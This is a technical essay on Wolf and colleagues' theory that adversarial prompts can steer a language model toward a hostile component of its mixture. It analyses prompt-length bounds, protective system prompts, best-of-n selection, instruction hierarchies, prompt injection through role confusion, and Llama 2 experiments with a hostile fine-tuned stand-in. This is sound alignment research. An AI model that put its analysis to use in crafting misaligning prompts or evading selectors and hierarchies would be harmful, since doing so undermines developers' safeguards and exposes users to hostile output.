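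*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the bound in nearly the same form as above. The total KL divergence of the true hypothesis from the mixture is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* calls the starting inequality, P ≥ αP₋ in the notation used here, the mixture's most important property. In BEB, P₋ takes the place of the true hypothesis and the attacker supplies the data, so the theorem that a good forecaster learns the truth implies that a language model adopts a bad behavior.

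Many of these results assume a finite alphabet, but BEB works with sentences, of which there are infinitely many. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends Solomonoff's result to countable alphabets, which covers sentences. It also gives bounds that hold with high probability. By Markov's inequality, the total divergence along a sampled text is at most (1/δ) ln(1/w) with probability at least 1 − δ, and the paper proves a sharper version of this bound.

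Markov's inequality also shows that most sampled prompts work if they are long enough. If a text of n sentences is sampled from P₋ and cut at a random point, the divergence there is on average at most log(1/α)/n. In the running example, with n = 40,000, the cut text is a working prompt at least 90% of the time. Such prompts are very long, but unlike Theorem 5, this argument requires no limit on the variance.

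So far the convergence concerns only the next sentence. For a ten-sentence answer, the derivation can use blocks of ten sentences as its unit. The total of log 1/α stays the same, so the bound becomes 4,000 blocks, or 40,000 sentences. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a mixture's forecasts of the entire future converge to those of the true hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also describes this theorem, which is known as the merging of opinions. For BEB, it means that a long enough text from P₋ brings the model's whole continuation into line with P₋, although the theorem gives no prompt length.

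### Must the component be bad after every prompt?

Definition 5 requires P₋ to score γ or worse after every possible prompt. This rules out some components that most people would call persistently bad. Suppose P₋ consists of hostile forum threads that turn friendly once someone apologizes. At any length, one thread in a thousand contains an apology and scores +0.9 from then on, while the others score −0.9. The supremum in Definition 5 is then +0.9, so the component fails the definition for every negative γ.

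The proof requires much less. Wolf and colleagues use the condition only in the last step, and only for the prompt that Lemma 3 supplies. But Lemma 3 selects this prompt for its likelihood ratio, and a text with an extreme ratio might be one of the rare threads with an apology.

One way around this is to use Theorem 5, under which most sufficiently long prompts from P₋ shift the weight. If 90% of these prompts shift the weight and 99.9% leave the component hostile, then at least 89.9% do both, and any of those will work.

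The log 1/α derivation avoids the problem because it averages over texts from P₋, so the component's behavior can be an average too. For n above 2 log(1/α)/ε², there is some length at which the expected gap between the model and P₋ is below ε. If P₋ scores γ on average over its own texts of that length, the model scores below γ + ε on average over the same texts, so at least one of them must bring the model's score below γ + ε. The forum component averages −0.898, so it qualifies with γ = −0.898 even though it fails Definition 5.

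The component only has to stay bad until the prompt ends and the answer begins. With α = e⁻²⁰ and no useful β, that could mean 4,000 sentences. With β = 5 it means five sentences, so a component that stays hostile for a page is persistent enough. This requirement is weaker than the one in Definition 5. On the component's own texts, the bad behavior must last longer than it takes to overcome the component's rarity.

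### Many ways to divide one model

Whether a model contains a suitable component depends on how one divides it, and any distribution can be divided in infinitely many ways. Economists had studied this problem long before BEB. In *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) describe a fair coin tossed forever. One can treat it as a single source, or as an even mixture of two sources that have a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance of heads on the first toss and are both fair from then on. Each sequence has the same probability under both descriptions, so no data could favor one over the other.

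Jackson and colleagues looked for a natural way to divide a process into sources that is neither too coarse nor too fine. For a coin whose unknown bias could be anything from 0 to 1, treating each possible bias as a separate source achieves this. Treating the whole process as one source is too coarse, because a long run of heads still changes the forecast for later tosses. If each infinite sequence of heads and tails were its own source, the division would be too fine, because nobody could learn the rest of a sequence from its beginning.

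They proved that such a division exists, and is essentially unique, if the process is "asymptotically mixing". Roughly, this means that after enough observation, further observations barely affect forecasts of the distant future. A process that keeps introducing new coins fails this condition and can lack a natural division. The published version, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, requires components that an observer can learn and that are sufficient for prediction.

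This theory gives the right answer for the model that ignores its context. The natural division has one component, the model itself, with an expectation of +0.98. Texts with a bad opening don't form a separate component because they differ from the rest only at the start, like the coin with an unusual first toss.

Cleo Nardo raised the same difficulty for language models in a comment on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo's 2023 essay on chatbots as weighted blends of characters. Nardo wrote that the essay's theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" because the model can be divided into characters in more than one way. Nardo compared this to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, where physicists can write one state as a sum of others in many ways and need a reason to prefer one.

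This objection doesn't make Theorem 1 false, because the theorem needs only one suitable division. Whether a prompt misaligns the model depends only on P. If several divisions meet the conditions, each gives a valid bound on the prompt length.

The objection does make it hard to treat α as a measurable property of a model. For a given P₋, the largest possible weight is the smallest value of P(x)/P₋(x) over all texts x that P₋ can produce, and any smaller positive weight is also valid. The largest weight may be completely different for another P₋. In the context-ignoring model, the weight of the bad component is 1% if the component is bad at the start and 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ if it is bad throughout. A claim that training has reduced α therefore means little without a specified component.

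### Do training sources supply the components?

Wolf and colleagues propose a natural choice, which is to group training sources into worse and better ones. In Appendix A.1, they argue that this division is always available because a language model assigns probabilities according to the statistics of its training text.

This gives the components a meaning, but it doesn't make any of them bad enough for the theorem, which requires a negative γ. Averaging guarantees only that one group behaves no better than the whole model. If a forum scores +0.6 and an encyclopedia +0.95, the forum becomes the "ill-behaved" component even though most of its sentences are polite. Selecting only the forum's most hostile threads would lower the score, but it would also lower α, and the threads would still have to stay hostile for long enough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on whether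 real models divide this way.

The argument also concerns a model of the training text, while chat models have gone through alignment training as well. Under the ideal form of that training, which multiplies each text's probability by exp(r(x)/τ)/Z, a component can survive intact. If rewards for whole texts span a range of at most R, this factor is never below e^(−R/τ), and so

new P(x) ≥ α e^(−R/τ) P₋(x).

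The original P₋ is still a component, and log 1/α has grown by at most R/τ, so a reward range R of 10τ would add at most 10 nats. But if the reward penalizes each bad sentence separately, R grows with the length of the text. The guaranteed weight of P₋ then shrinks with each additional sentence, as the weight of the all-bad component does in the context-ignoring model, and the guarantee can disappear.

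Real training also only approximates the ideal mixture, and the approximation can be worst where the theorem needs it to be good. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a model whose average loss on data from a mixture is within η bits of the best possible. In a component of weight w, an exact mixture has a total squared prediction error of order log 1/w. Li and Teng proved that the approximate model's error can be larger by an amount of order η/w. With w = e⁻²⁰ and η at a thousandth of a bit, η/w is about 485,000. In their construction, the model predicts badly after an opening that is very rare in the mixture but certain in one component. The weighted average of the extra error over all components is only of order η, so it would be hard to detect with ordinary tests.

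The same idea works against BEB. In the running example, where P₋ scores −0.8 and P₊ scores +0.9, we can alter the model by capping the posterior weight of P₋ at one half. The altered model never scores below +0.05, so no prompt misaligns it for any negative γ. Yet it predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original. Averaged over texts from the original model, the posterior weight of P₋ always equals α, so it exceeds one half with probability at most 2α. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, so over a text of 1,000 sentences the average loss rises by at most 2,000α, or about four millionths of a bit. A developer could not tell the two models apart by how well they predict the training data, even though a five-sentence prompt misaligns only the original.

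## Distinguishability: how fast a prompt can shift the balance

The capped model in the last example is safe because no amount of evidence can push the weight of P₋ past one half. An ordinary mixture has no such cap. In that case β, the minimum average evidence per sentence, sets how fast the weight shifts to P₋.

### A blatant persona and a subtle one

Suppose the good component writes one hostile sentence in 1,000 and the bad component writes nine in ten, but the two are otherwise identical. A hostile sentence then gives log(0.9/0.001) = 6.80 nats for P₋, and a civil one gives 2.30 nats against it. The average over text from P₋ is

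0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 5.89 nats per sentence.

The running example needs 23.7 nats, so five sentences are enough.

A bad component could also produce mostly the same kind of text as the good one. In this example, one in 20 of its sentences is false, compared with one in 1,000 for the good component. Each false sentence adds 3.91 nats of evidence for P₋, but the other 95% of its sentences are true, and each true one subtracts 0.05 nats. The average is 0.15 nats per sentence, about a fortieth of the figure for the blatant persona.

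The liar also fails Definition 5 if B rates single sentences, because telling the truth 95% of the time gives it an expected score of +0.90. The theorem covers the liar only if B rates longer units, such as passages of 50 sentences that score −1 if they contain a lie and +1 otherwise. About 92% of the passages from P₋ then contain a lie, compared with 5% of those from P₊, so the expected scores are −0.85 and +0.90. Each passage gives 7.4 nats, so the guaranteed prompt is four passages long, or 200 sentences.

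### Why the direction matters

The KL divergence from P₋ to P₊ in Definition 2 averages over text from P₋ because that is the kind of text the attacker puts in the prompt. A good prompt is likely under P₋ and very unlikely under P₊. Sentences that are likely only under P₊ don't help the attacker.

The two directions of the KL divergence can give very different numbers, especially when the bad component is bad because it leaves something out. Suppose P₊ adds a safety warning to half of its answers about medicines, while P₋ gives the same answers without warnings. A single warning shows that a text came from P₊, so the KL divergence of P₊ from P₋ is infinite. But an answer with no warning is only twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊, so the divergence of P₋ from P₊ is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per answer, and the guaranteed prompt contains 35 answers.

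β also compares P₋ with P₊, not with the whole model. No component of positive weight is β-distinguishable from the whole model, because the total divergence between them can't exceed log 1/α, however long the text. Wolf and colleagues make use of this in their experiments, where they treat the shrinking divergence between the model and a badly behaved stand-in for P₋ as the sign that misalignment is under way.

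### What distinguishability buys

In the running example, the general bound from the previous section is 4,000 sentences for any β. The table shows how the prompt length in Theorem 1 depends on β.

| β (nats per sentence) | Factor on the odds per sentence | Sentences needed by Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 237 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2,369 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 23,689 |

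The two bounds cross at a β of about 0.006. Below that, the general bound guarantees the shorter prompt.

Distinguishability also reduces the extra prompt length needed for greater precision. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the general bound from 4,000 sentences to 400,000, but at β = 5 it adds only about half a sentence to the length in Theorem 1.

### Why misalignment does not depend on it

The general bound shows that a prompt can misalign the model without distinguishability, because P₊ behaves about as badly as P₋ wherever the two are hard to tell apart. By Pinsker's inequality, if the next sentence gives on average at most 0.005 nats of evidence for distinguishing them, their behavior expectations differ by at most 0.1. The model's behavior expectation is then within 0.1 of P₋'s, whatever the weights on P₊ and P₋.

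Pinsker's inequality also sets a minimum for β when the good component, P₊, stays good. In the running example, the two components always score 1.7 apart, so the next sentence must give at least 1.7²/2, or about 1.45 nats, and the guaranteed prompt can't be longer than 17 sentences. A length in the thousands is possible only if P₊ behaves worse as bad text accumulates.

A P₊ that stays polite through any amount of abuse is easy to tell from P₋, which shortens the prompt needed to shift the balance. This is awkward for developers, because such politeness sounds like the goal of alignment training. The chat model that Wolf and colleagues used as P₊ stayed well behaved when given hostile prompts, which they say is why the measured divergence remained large.

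### Evidence that fades

Definition 2 requires more than β nats of evidence from every sentence, no matter how many came before. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues weaken this requirement as the prompt grows, so that the nth sentence need only give about β/n^η nats, for some η between 0 and 1. Each of the first n sentences gives at least β/n^η, so together they give at least βn^(1−η). This total still grows without limit, so the proof still works with a longer prompt.

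For η = 0.5 and β = 5, the total is at least 5√n. This bound reaches 23.7 nats when n is (23.7/5)² = 22.4, so 23 sentences are enough, compared with five when the evidence does not fade. The bound overestimates the number needed because it treats every sentence as if it were as weak as the last one. Adding up the actual terms gives ten sentences.

The next table uses the actual sums, assuming the nth sentence gives exactly 5/n^η nats. The last column is for a component a billion times rarer.

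| η | Growth of total evidence | Sentences needed | Sentences needed if a billion times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proportional to n | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | like √n | 10 | 27 |
| 1 | like log n | 64 | 4,045 |
| 2 | never exceeds 8.2 nats | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The appendix does not cover η = 1, where the logarithm in Theorem 1 disappears. The total evidence is then about β log n, so the prompt length needed grows as a power of the rarity, (1/α)^(1/β). For the original component, that length is still manageable with β = 5, but it is about 11 billion sentences with β = 1.

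When η is greater than 1, the total evidence stays finite however long the prompt is. With η = 2 and β = 5, even an endless prompt raises the odds of P₋ from 1 in 485 million to only about 1 in 130,000, so P₊ still has almost all the weight.

The model still misbehaves in both cases. At η = 2, the 32nd sentence gives less than 0.005 nats, so after some prompt of 31 sentences P₊ is within 0.1 of P₋. The components' weights have hardly changed, but the two are now so similar that the weights no longer matter. At η = 1, P₊ gets this close to P₋ after 999 sentences, well before the 4,045 that the rarer component would need to become dominant.

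All of this requires P₋ to keep behaving badly. Two sources that come to write the same text must also come to behave the same way, but both could end up polite. If hostile threads calm down after a page or two, the evidence fades because P₋ has improved. P₋ is then no longer persistent, so the theorem doesn't apply. A developer therefore can't use fading evidence alone to judge whether a model is safe.

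Experiments on real models suggest that evidence does accumulate more slowly than the number of examples grows. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. They fitted a curve of the form in the appendix, in which the log-odds on the persona start at a fixed level and rise in proportion to N^(1−η), where N is the number of examples. Across five personas, the predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior, and two other small models gave similar results.

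Despite the match, the fading may come from imperfect updating by the model, which BEB leaves out, rather than from the text becoming less informative. Every example in these prompts fits the persona equally well, so in Bigelow and colleagues' account an ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same amount from each. They added the discount because real models learn more slowly than that.

Narcissism may be a real example of a persona with low β. The model needed more examples to switch to it than to the other four personas, and also responded less to small amounts of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the examples give a weaker signal for this trait. A low prior alone could explain the late switch, but not the weak response to steering.

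### Rarer, but easier to pick out

The tipping point, where the two components have equal weight, comes after about log(1/α)/β sentences. A developer who knows only that training has lowered α can't tell whether this number has gone up or down.

In the hostile persona example, if log 1/α is 10 before training and P₊ writes a hostile sentence 5% of the time, the evidence β is 2.38 nats per sentence and the tipping point is at 4.2 sentences. If training then raises log 1/α to 20 and cuts the hostile sentences of P₊ to one in 1,000, but leaves P₋ unchanged, the bad component becomes about 22,000 times rarer and ordinary users see about fifty times less hostility. But β rises to 5.89, so the tipping point comes earlier, at 3.4 sentences. Training moves the tipping point earlier whenever β grows by a larger factor than log 1/α.

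Rarity and separability can also change in ways that help the defender. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding more toxic text to a model's original training data made the model more toxic, but also made its internal representation of toxicity less entangled with other features. After steering was applied to remove toxicity, the models trained on more toxic text were less toxic than those trained on less.

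### Does human feedback make bad behavior easier to reach?

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, both lowers α and raises β. RLHF might then make bad behaviors rarer in ordinary use but "more easily accessible via adversarial prompts". They leave this as an open question.

As evidence, they compared Llama 2 13B before and after such training. They measured how quickly each model converged to a badly behaved stand-in as the prompt grew, and read β from the slope of the curve. For both behaviors they tested, the original model's β was between 1 and 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the chat model's.

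This is weak support even for the claim about β. The curve starts at roughly log 1/α and can't fall below zero, so it has little room for a steep slope when the behavior is common in the model, whatever the model's true β. The prompts also differed in format, with the markers that separate turns in a conversation for the chat model and line breaks for the original model.

The chat model was not easier to misalign either. After one sentence, the original model already gave some bad replies, while the chat model gave only good ones.

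Theory gives another reason to doubt that the prompt gets shorter. Suppose the idealized training described earlier applies a single penalty of 10τ to any text that contains an insult, and that P₋ insults in every sentence while P₊ almost never does. Training then divides the prior odds on P₋ by about 22,000. But it also makes insults about 22,000 times rarer under P₊, so the first insult in a prompt gives 10 extra nats of evidence for P₋. The two changes cancel exactly, so after one insult the trained model continues just as the untrained one would.

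If the penalty applies to every insult separately, the prompt cancels only the penalties on its own sentences. The penalties on later insults keep the odds on P₋ below their old level. The evidence per sentence also rises in this case, but the attacker needs more text than before. A shorter prompt would work only if real training departed from the ideal.

The most direct later test points against the conjecture. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using a curve that separates a behavior's prior from how readily the model learns it from examples. The researchers concluded that tuning had lowered the prior of harmful behaviors but not their learnability. If tuning had raised β, the tuned model should have needed less evidence to overcome the same deficit in the prior.

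That conclusion depends on the choice of curve, and other curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit about as well. The result may also depend on the training method. In small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that light fine-tuning on good examples mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts and so is closer to RLHF, also changed what the models had learned about each source. It lowered the probabilities they gave to typical text, even text from the source it was meant to favor, whereas the conjecture describes a rise in β.

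Some support comes from research on model weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.001% or less of a model's weights to zero sharply reduced its harmful answers, with limited damage to its other abilities. This worked better in aligned models than in the same models before alignment. Across training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, the separation between harmful answers and other abilities emerged gradually, especially after preference optimization.

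So alignment training seems to set harmful behavior apart in some sense. But Orgad and colleagues measured separation between weights, whereas β concerns the probabilities of sentences. A behavior could depend on its own small set of weights and still produce text that is fairly likely under P₊.

Another comparison found no effect of safety training in either direction, though it used further training instead of prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of GPT-4o and a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, both on incorrect answers. The two became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. If safety training had made a bad persona much easier to bring out by any means, the safety-trained version should have become more misaligned.

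## System prompts, conversations and choosing the best of several answers

Theorem 1 assumes that the attacker writes the whole prompt. In a real chat service, the developer usually writes the opening, the model's replies come between the user's messages, and software may choose among several answers before the user sees one. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to each of these cases. They use the same log-odds argument, but each defense adds evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to cancel.

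### A protective opening prompt

Suppose a developer starts every conversation with a protective text s₀, such as a page of polite and helpful answers. After this text, P₋ has weight w₋(s₀) instead of α, so the attacker faces Theorem 1 again with a rarer bad component. Working out how much rarer takes some new assumptions:

- Prompt-distinguishability (Definition 3): after any text that ends with a negative sentence, meaning one with B < 0, P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊. Definition 2 covers only text that P₋ has written from the start. After a page of politeness the two components might continue alike, and the negative sentence is there to separate them again.
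- An upper bound β′: when P₊ writes the text, each sentence gives on average less than β′ nats of evidence for P₊ over P₋.
- σ-similarity (Definition 4): this is the limit on variance from Theorem 5, now applied to text from P₊.
- Positivity (Definition 6): after any text, every negative sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊.

Let |s₀| be the number of sentences in s₀. Theorem 2 says that if the developer samples s₀ from P₊, then with probability at least 1 − δ the attacker can bring the behavior expectation below γ + ε with a prompt of

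(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1 sentences.

(The preprint prints log 1/δ in place of log 1/ε. The proof gives log 1/ε, which is also what Wolf and colleagues print in the published version.)

The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The second cancels the average evidence in the protective text, and the third allows for a text that is stronger than average. The extra sentence is negative and starts the attack, so that Definition 3 applies.

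With β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ/β = 0.35, which are estimates from the Llama 2 experiments, and with log 1/α = 20, ε = δ = 0.1 and ten protective sentences, the total is

1.2 + 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 20.7,

or 21 sentences. Without the protective text, two would do. A hundred protective sentences raise the figure to 164.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the estimates of β′ and σ come from text by the badly behaved model, and the theorem requires their values for text from P₊. The values for the two kinds of text can differ enormously. In the earlier example about medicines, β′ is infinite because a single safety warning rules out P₋. If P₋ wrote a warning once in a million answers, one warning would add 13.1 nats of evidence for P₊. The attacker gains only 0.69 nats from each answer without a warning, so canceling one warning would take 19 such answers.

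### How much protection is proved?

Theorem 2 doesn't establish Wolf and colleagues' claim that the misaligning prompt "must be linear in the length of the preset aligning prompt", because, like Theorem 1, it gives only an upper bound on the misaligning prompt's length. In the example, the protective text supplies at most about 370 nats with 90% probability. A single 40-word sentence could cancel that if each word were on average 10,000 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. The assumptions allow such a sentence, though it would be extreme. In the paper's experiment, a default aligning prompt delayed misalignment by only about one sentence.

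Real system prompts are also not samples from P₊. They consist mostly of instructions, and an instruction to be polite is not an example of polite conversation. Many rude forums have rules that demand courtesy, so such an instruction might favor P₊ by only a few nats. The attacker has to cancel only the evidence that the text provides.

If a system prompt only changes the mixture's weights, it should make a model more or less cautious in general without making it better at spotting dangerous requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found roughly this. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, and measured each model's tendency to refuse separately from its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 had a stronger tendency to refuse under prompts that emphasized refusing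 than under prompts that emphasized answering. The effects on telling requests apart were smaller and less consistent. This result fits the mixture account, but it also fits almost any account in which a prompt can make a model more cautious. The study also tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Is positivity plausible?

As stated, positivity is hard to believe. A manual for content moderators is well behaved, but after the words "here is a comment you should remove", it may be more likely than a hostile forum to continue with a particular insult. This only has to happen for one sentence after one text to violate Definition 6.

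The proof uses positivity only for the negative sentence that starts the attack. At that point, the attack only needs some negative sentence to be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, which nearly follows from Definition 5. With γ = −0.8, P₋ must write negative sentences at least 80% of the time, because no score is below −1. If P₊ writes them less often than that, at least one negative sentence must be more probable under P₋, and the attacker can start with it.

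### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the prompt. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model declines, the refusal is evidence for P₊, and the user's next message has to outweigh it. Theorem 3 gives a sufficient amount of user text for a conversation with n replies, where |aᵢ| is the length of the ith reply:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + Σᵢ [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n sentences.

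Each reply adds the same two terms that the protective text did in Theorem 2. Each message also needs its own negative sentence to restore distinguishability. The n is under the square root because the bound must hold for all n replies at once. The β′ bound must also hold after text that ends with a negative sentence.

The theorem also bounds how long each message needs to be, which matters when a service caps messages below the length a single prompt would need. With log 1/α = 20 and β = 20, this bound adds nothing, since two sentences in the first message are enough. If log 1/α were 1,000, which a long protective prompt could bring about, a single prompt would need 51 sentences. Over five turns with three-sentence replies, the user would need about 100 sentences in total, but no message would have to be longer than 20. A cap of 20 sentences would therefore not make this model safe. A cap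 of four might, because three good sentences can add 90 nats in favor of P₊, while four hostile ones are guaranteed to offset only 80.

This calculation is pessimistic for the attacker because it treats every reply as coming from P₊. In an exact mixture, a reply comes from P₋ with probability w₋, and it then counts as evidence for P₋. The weight of P₋ stays the same when averaged over the model's possible replies. In the running example, four hostile sentences make the odds even. Half of the conversations then get a reply from P₋, and if its first sentence gives the usual 5 nats, the odds on P₋ rise to 148 to 1. The other half get a reply from P₊ and move back toward P₊.

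### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, the defender draws n answers to the same prompt and shows only the one with the highest behavior score. Theorem 4 says that the attacker then needs

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 + log n) sentences.

For n = 1,000 and β = 5, the extra term is 6.91/5 = 1.38 sentences. This raises the guarantee in the running example from 4.74 to 6.12, or from five whole sentences to seven. In return, the defender has to generate 1,000 answers instead of one. Adding ten sentences this way would take e⁵⁰ answers, or about 5 × 10²¹.

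The attacker needs so little extra because all n answers are drawn after the same prompt. The user sees a bad answer only if all n are bad, which has probability w₋ⁿ, so the attacker must make the remaining share of P₊ about n times smaller, which takes log n more nats. The table assumes that every sentence from P₋ scores exactly −0.8 and every sentence from P₊ scores +0.9.

| Sentences in prompt | Expectation with one answer | Chance that all 1,000 answers are bad | Expectation with best of 1,000 |
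|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.05 | practically zero | +0.90 |
| 5 | −0.79 | 0.12% | +0.90 |
| 6 | −0.80 | 95.6% | −0.72 |
| 7 | −0.80 | 99.97% | −0.80 |

The assumption about exact scores matters because Theorem 4 is false under the conditions that Wolf and colleagues state. Definition 5 limits only the *average* score of P₋. Suppose nine in ten of its sentences score −1 and the tenth scores +1, which also averages −0.8. A thousand draws from P₋ alone are then practically certain to include a good answer, and a perfect selector will find it, so no prompt misaligns this system. The proof wrongly treats the chosen answer as an ordinary sample from P₋ whenever all n answers come from P₋, although the selector would choose the best of them. The theorem does hold if every sentence from P₋ scores γ or lower.

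But a perfect selector is unrealistic, and small errors matter a lot when good answers are scarce. After five hostile sentences in the running example, 1,000 answers include about 993 bad ones and seven good ones. Suppose the selector mistakes 1% of bad answers for good ones and picks at random among those it approves. It then approves about ten bad answers along with the seven good ones, so the user gets a bad answer around 60% of the time, instead of 0.12% with a perfect selector. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because both groups grow in proportion.

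If the selector is a language model that reads the conversation, the attacker's text may also affect its judgment. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) compared five safeguards, including one in which OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini chose among four of its own answers. Most of the five made the original model more robust, but they did little for a version already trained to resist such attacks, and some made that version less robust.

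### Who is speaking?

These theorems all treat a sentence the same way, whoever wrote it. The proofs join the developer's text, the user's messages and the model's replies into one string and compare its probability under P₋ and P₊.

This can be badly wrong for a chat model. A user's insult is mainly evidence about the user. Records of well-behaved assistants include many hostile users, so a P₊ that resembles those records would give insults from users about the same probability as P₋ does. Hostile messages would then barely change the odds. Most of the evidence would have to come from the assistant's turns, which the user doesn't write.

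Developers also train models to give different sources of instructions different authority, an arrangement called an instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines it formally by attaching a privilege level to each message. It ranks the system prompt first, then the user, then earlier conversation, and finally tool output. Guo and colleagues use a similar ranking and add a rule for conflicts. Under this rule, the model starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranking, using each source's instructions to narrow the set. It ignores any instruction that would leave no possible response.

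A model that followed this rule perfectly would never insult anyone after a system prompt that forbids insults, whatever the user wrote. This would not contradict Theorem 2. Such a model could give positive weight to a component that insults people after any text only if that component assigned the system prompt zero probability. β′ would then be infinite, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

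Training makes models more resistant to attack but doesn't fully protect them. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicts that another model kept generating, such as attempts to extract a secret PIN. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The success rate of paid human testers, who could refine their attacks, fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task. But an automated attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against the finished model kept improving. An attack in these tests succeeds if the model breaks a single rule, so the results don't show whether the model would keep misbehaving, as a persistent component would.

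*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that trains models to reason about whether a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. Despite such training, a model can still give a user's request too much weight internally, so that an unsafe request overrides the developer's rule, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn to rank instructions by fewer than five levels of privilege, and that it is unclear whether they can generalize to more.

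A model must also recognize who is speaking before it can apply any ranking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by wrapping whole conversations in tags that marked them as tool output. The models' internal representations of the speaker followed the style of the writing more than the tags, especially for text in the assistant's style. A user who writes in that style may therefore get the model to treat the user's text as its own. This would bring the model closer to the theorem's setting, where the prompt is a single string with no separate speakers.

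## The authors' experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a fairly small chat model that Meta released in 2023 and that newer models have long since surpassed. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a model, they trained a stand-in for it, measured how its text differed from the chat model's, and used the stand-in's text as prompts.

### Building the stand-in

The training material came from a 2022 dataset that Ethan Perez and colleagues generated largely with a language model. It covers more than 100 behaviors, with 500 positive and 500 negative statements for each. For "agreeableness", one positive statement is about treating people with kindness and respect, and one negative statement is "I treat people coldly". Each statement in the original dataset comes with a question about whether the model would say it, but Wolf and colleagues used only the statements.

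They then fine-tuned the chat model on 450 of the negative statements using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. To keep the stand-in's output hostile over longer texts, they joined the statements in groups of three. They tried two versions, which gave opposite results. One separated the statements with line breaks, and the other with the markers that open and close a user's turn in a Llama 2 chat.

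To check the method, they trained good and bad stand-ins from the older LLaMA models for 100 behaviors, and classified each statement by which of the two gave it the higher probability. Accuracy was typically above 95%, though for the 7B model it fell to 80% on statements about wanting to acquire data. So the stand-ins had learned to distinguish good statements from bad ones, but this check can't show that the original model contained anything like them.

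### Twenty nats in eight tokens

The first experiment used the line-break version as P₋ and the unmodified chat model as P₊. The stand-in generated ten prompts at each of several lengths, then 64 eight-token continuations of each prompt. The average log-likelihood ratio of each prompt's continuations estimates the KL divergence after that prompt.

For agreeableness, the divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, which gave the estimates β ≈ 20 and β′ ≈ 30 used earlier. The variance, estimated from 30 sampled texts, grew by at most about 50 per sentence, so σ² ≈ 50 and σ is about 7, or 0.35 of β. For anti-immigration, the other behavior reported in detail, β was about half as large.

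Twenty nats over eight tokens is 2.5 nats per token, so the stand-in typically gave each token about 12 times the probability that the chat model did. Some of this gap probably comes from style. The stand-in writes one short first-person statement after another, which a chat model rarely does, so a stand-in trained on the agreeable statements might also have been easy to tell from the chat model. Comparing the two stand-ins with each other would have come closer to isolating the behavior.

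Wolf and colleagues also adapted the test to Theorem 2, which assumes that a negative sentence makes the two components distinguishable. They gave both models an opening of neutral text that ended in one negative sentence. The divergence was lower during the neutral part and rose to about 20 nats after the negative sentence. This fits the assumption, although Definition 3 requires the same of every possible opening.

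### The chat model gives way

The second experiment used the turn-marker version of the stand-in, and the chat model served as the whole model P. The theory predicts that P becomes more like P₋ as a prompt from P₋ gets longer, and it did. The divergence between P and P₋ started at 18 to 30 nats across the two behaviors. For agreeableness, it fell to near zero after about three sentences.

To see whether behavior changed too, Wolf and colleagues sampled ten prompts of at least ten sentences and drew 32 replies after each sentence. They labeled each reply by hand as good (1) or bad (0), judging only its first sentence, so the behavior expectation here is the share of good replies instead of an average on a scale from −1 to +1. Every reply was good after one hostile sentence, but the share dropped at around three sentences, close to where the divergence disappeared. With the default protective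 prompt, the drop came about one sentence later.

The model gave two kinds of reply, some negative and some that tried to avoid negativity. A mixture of two components would produce this pattern if both had substantial weight.

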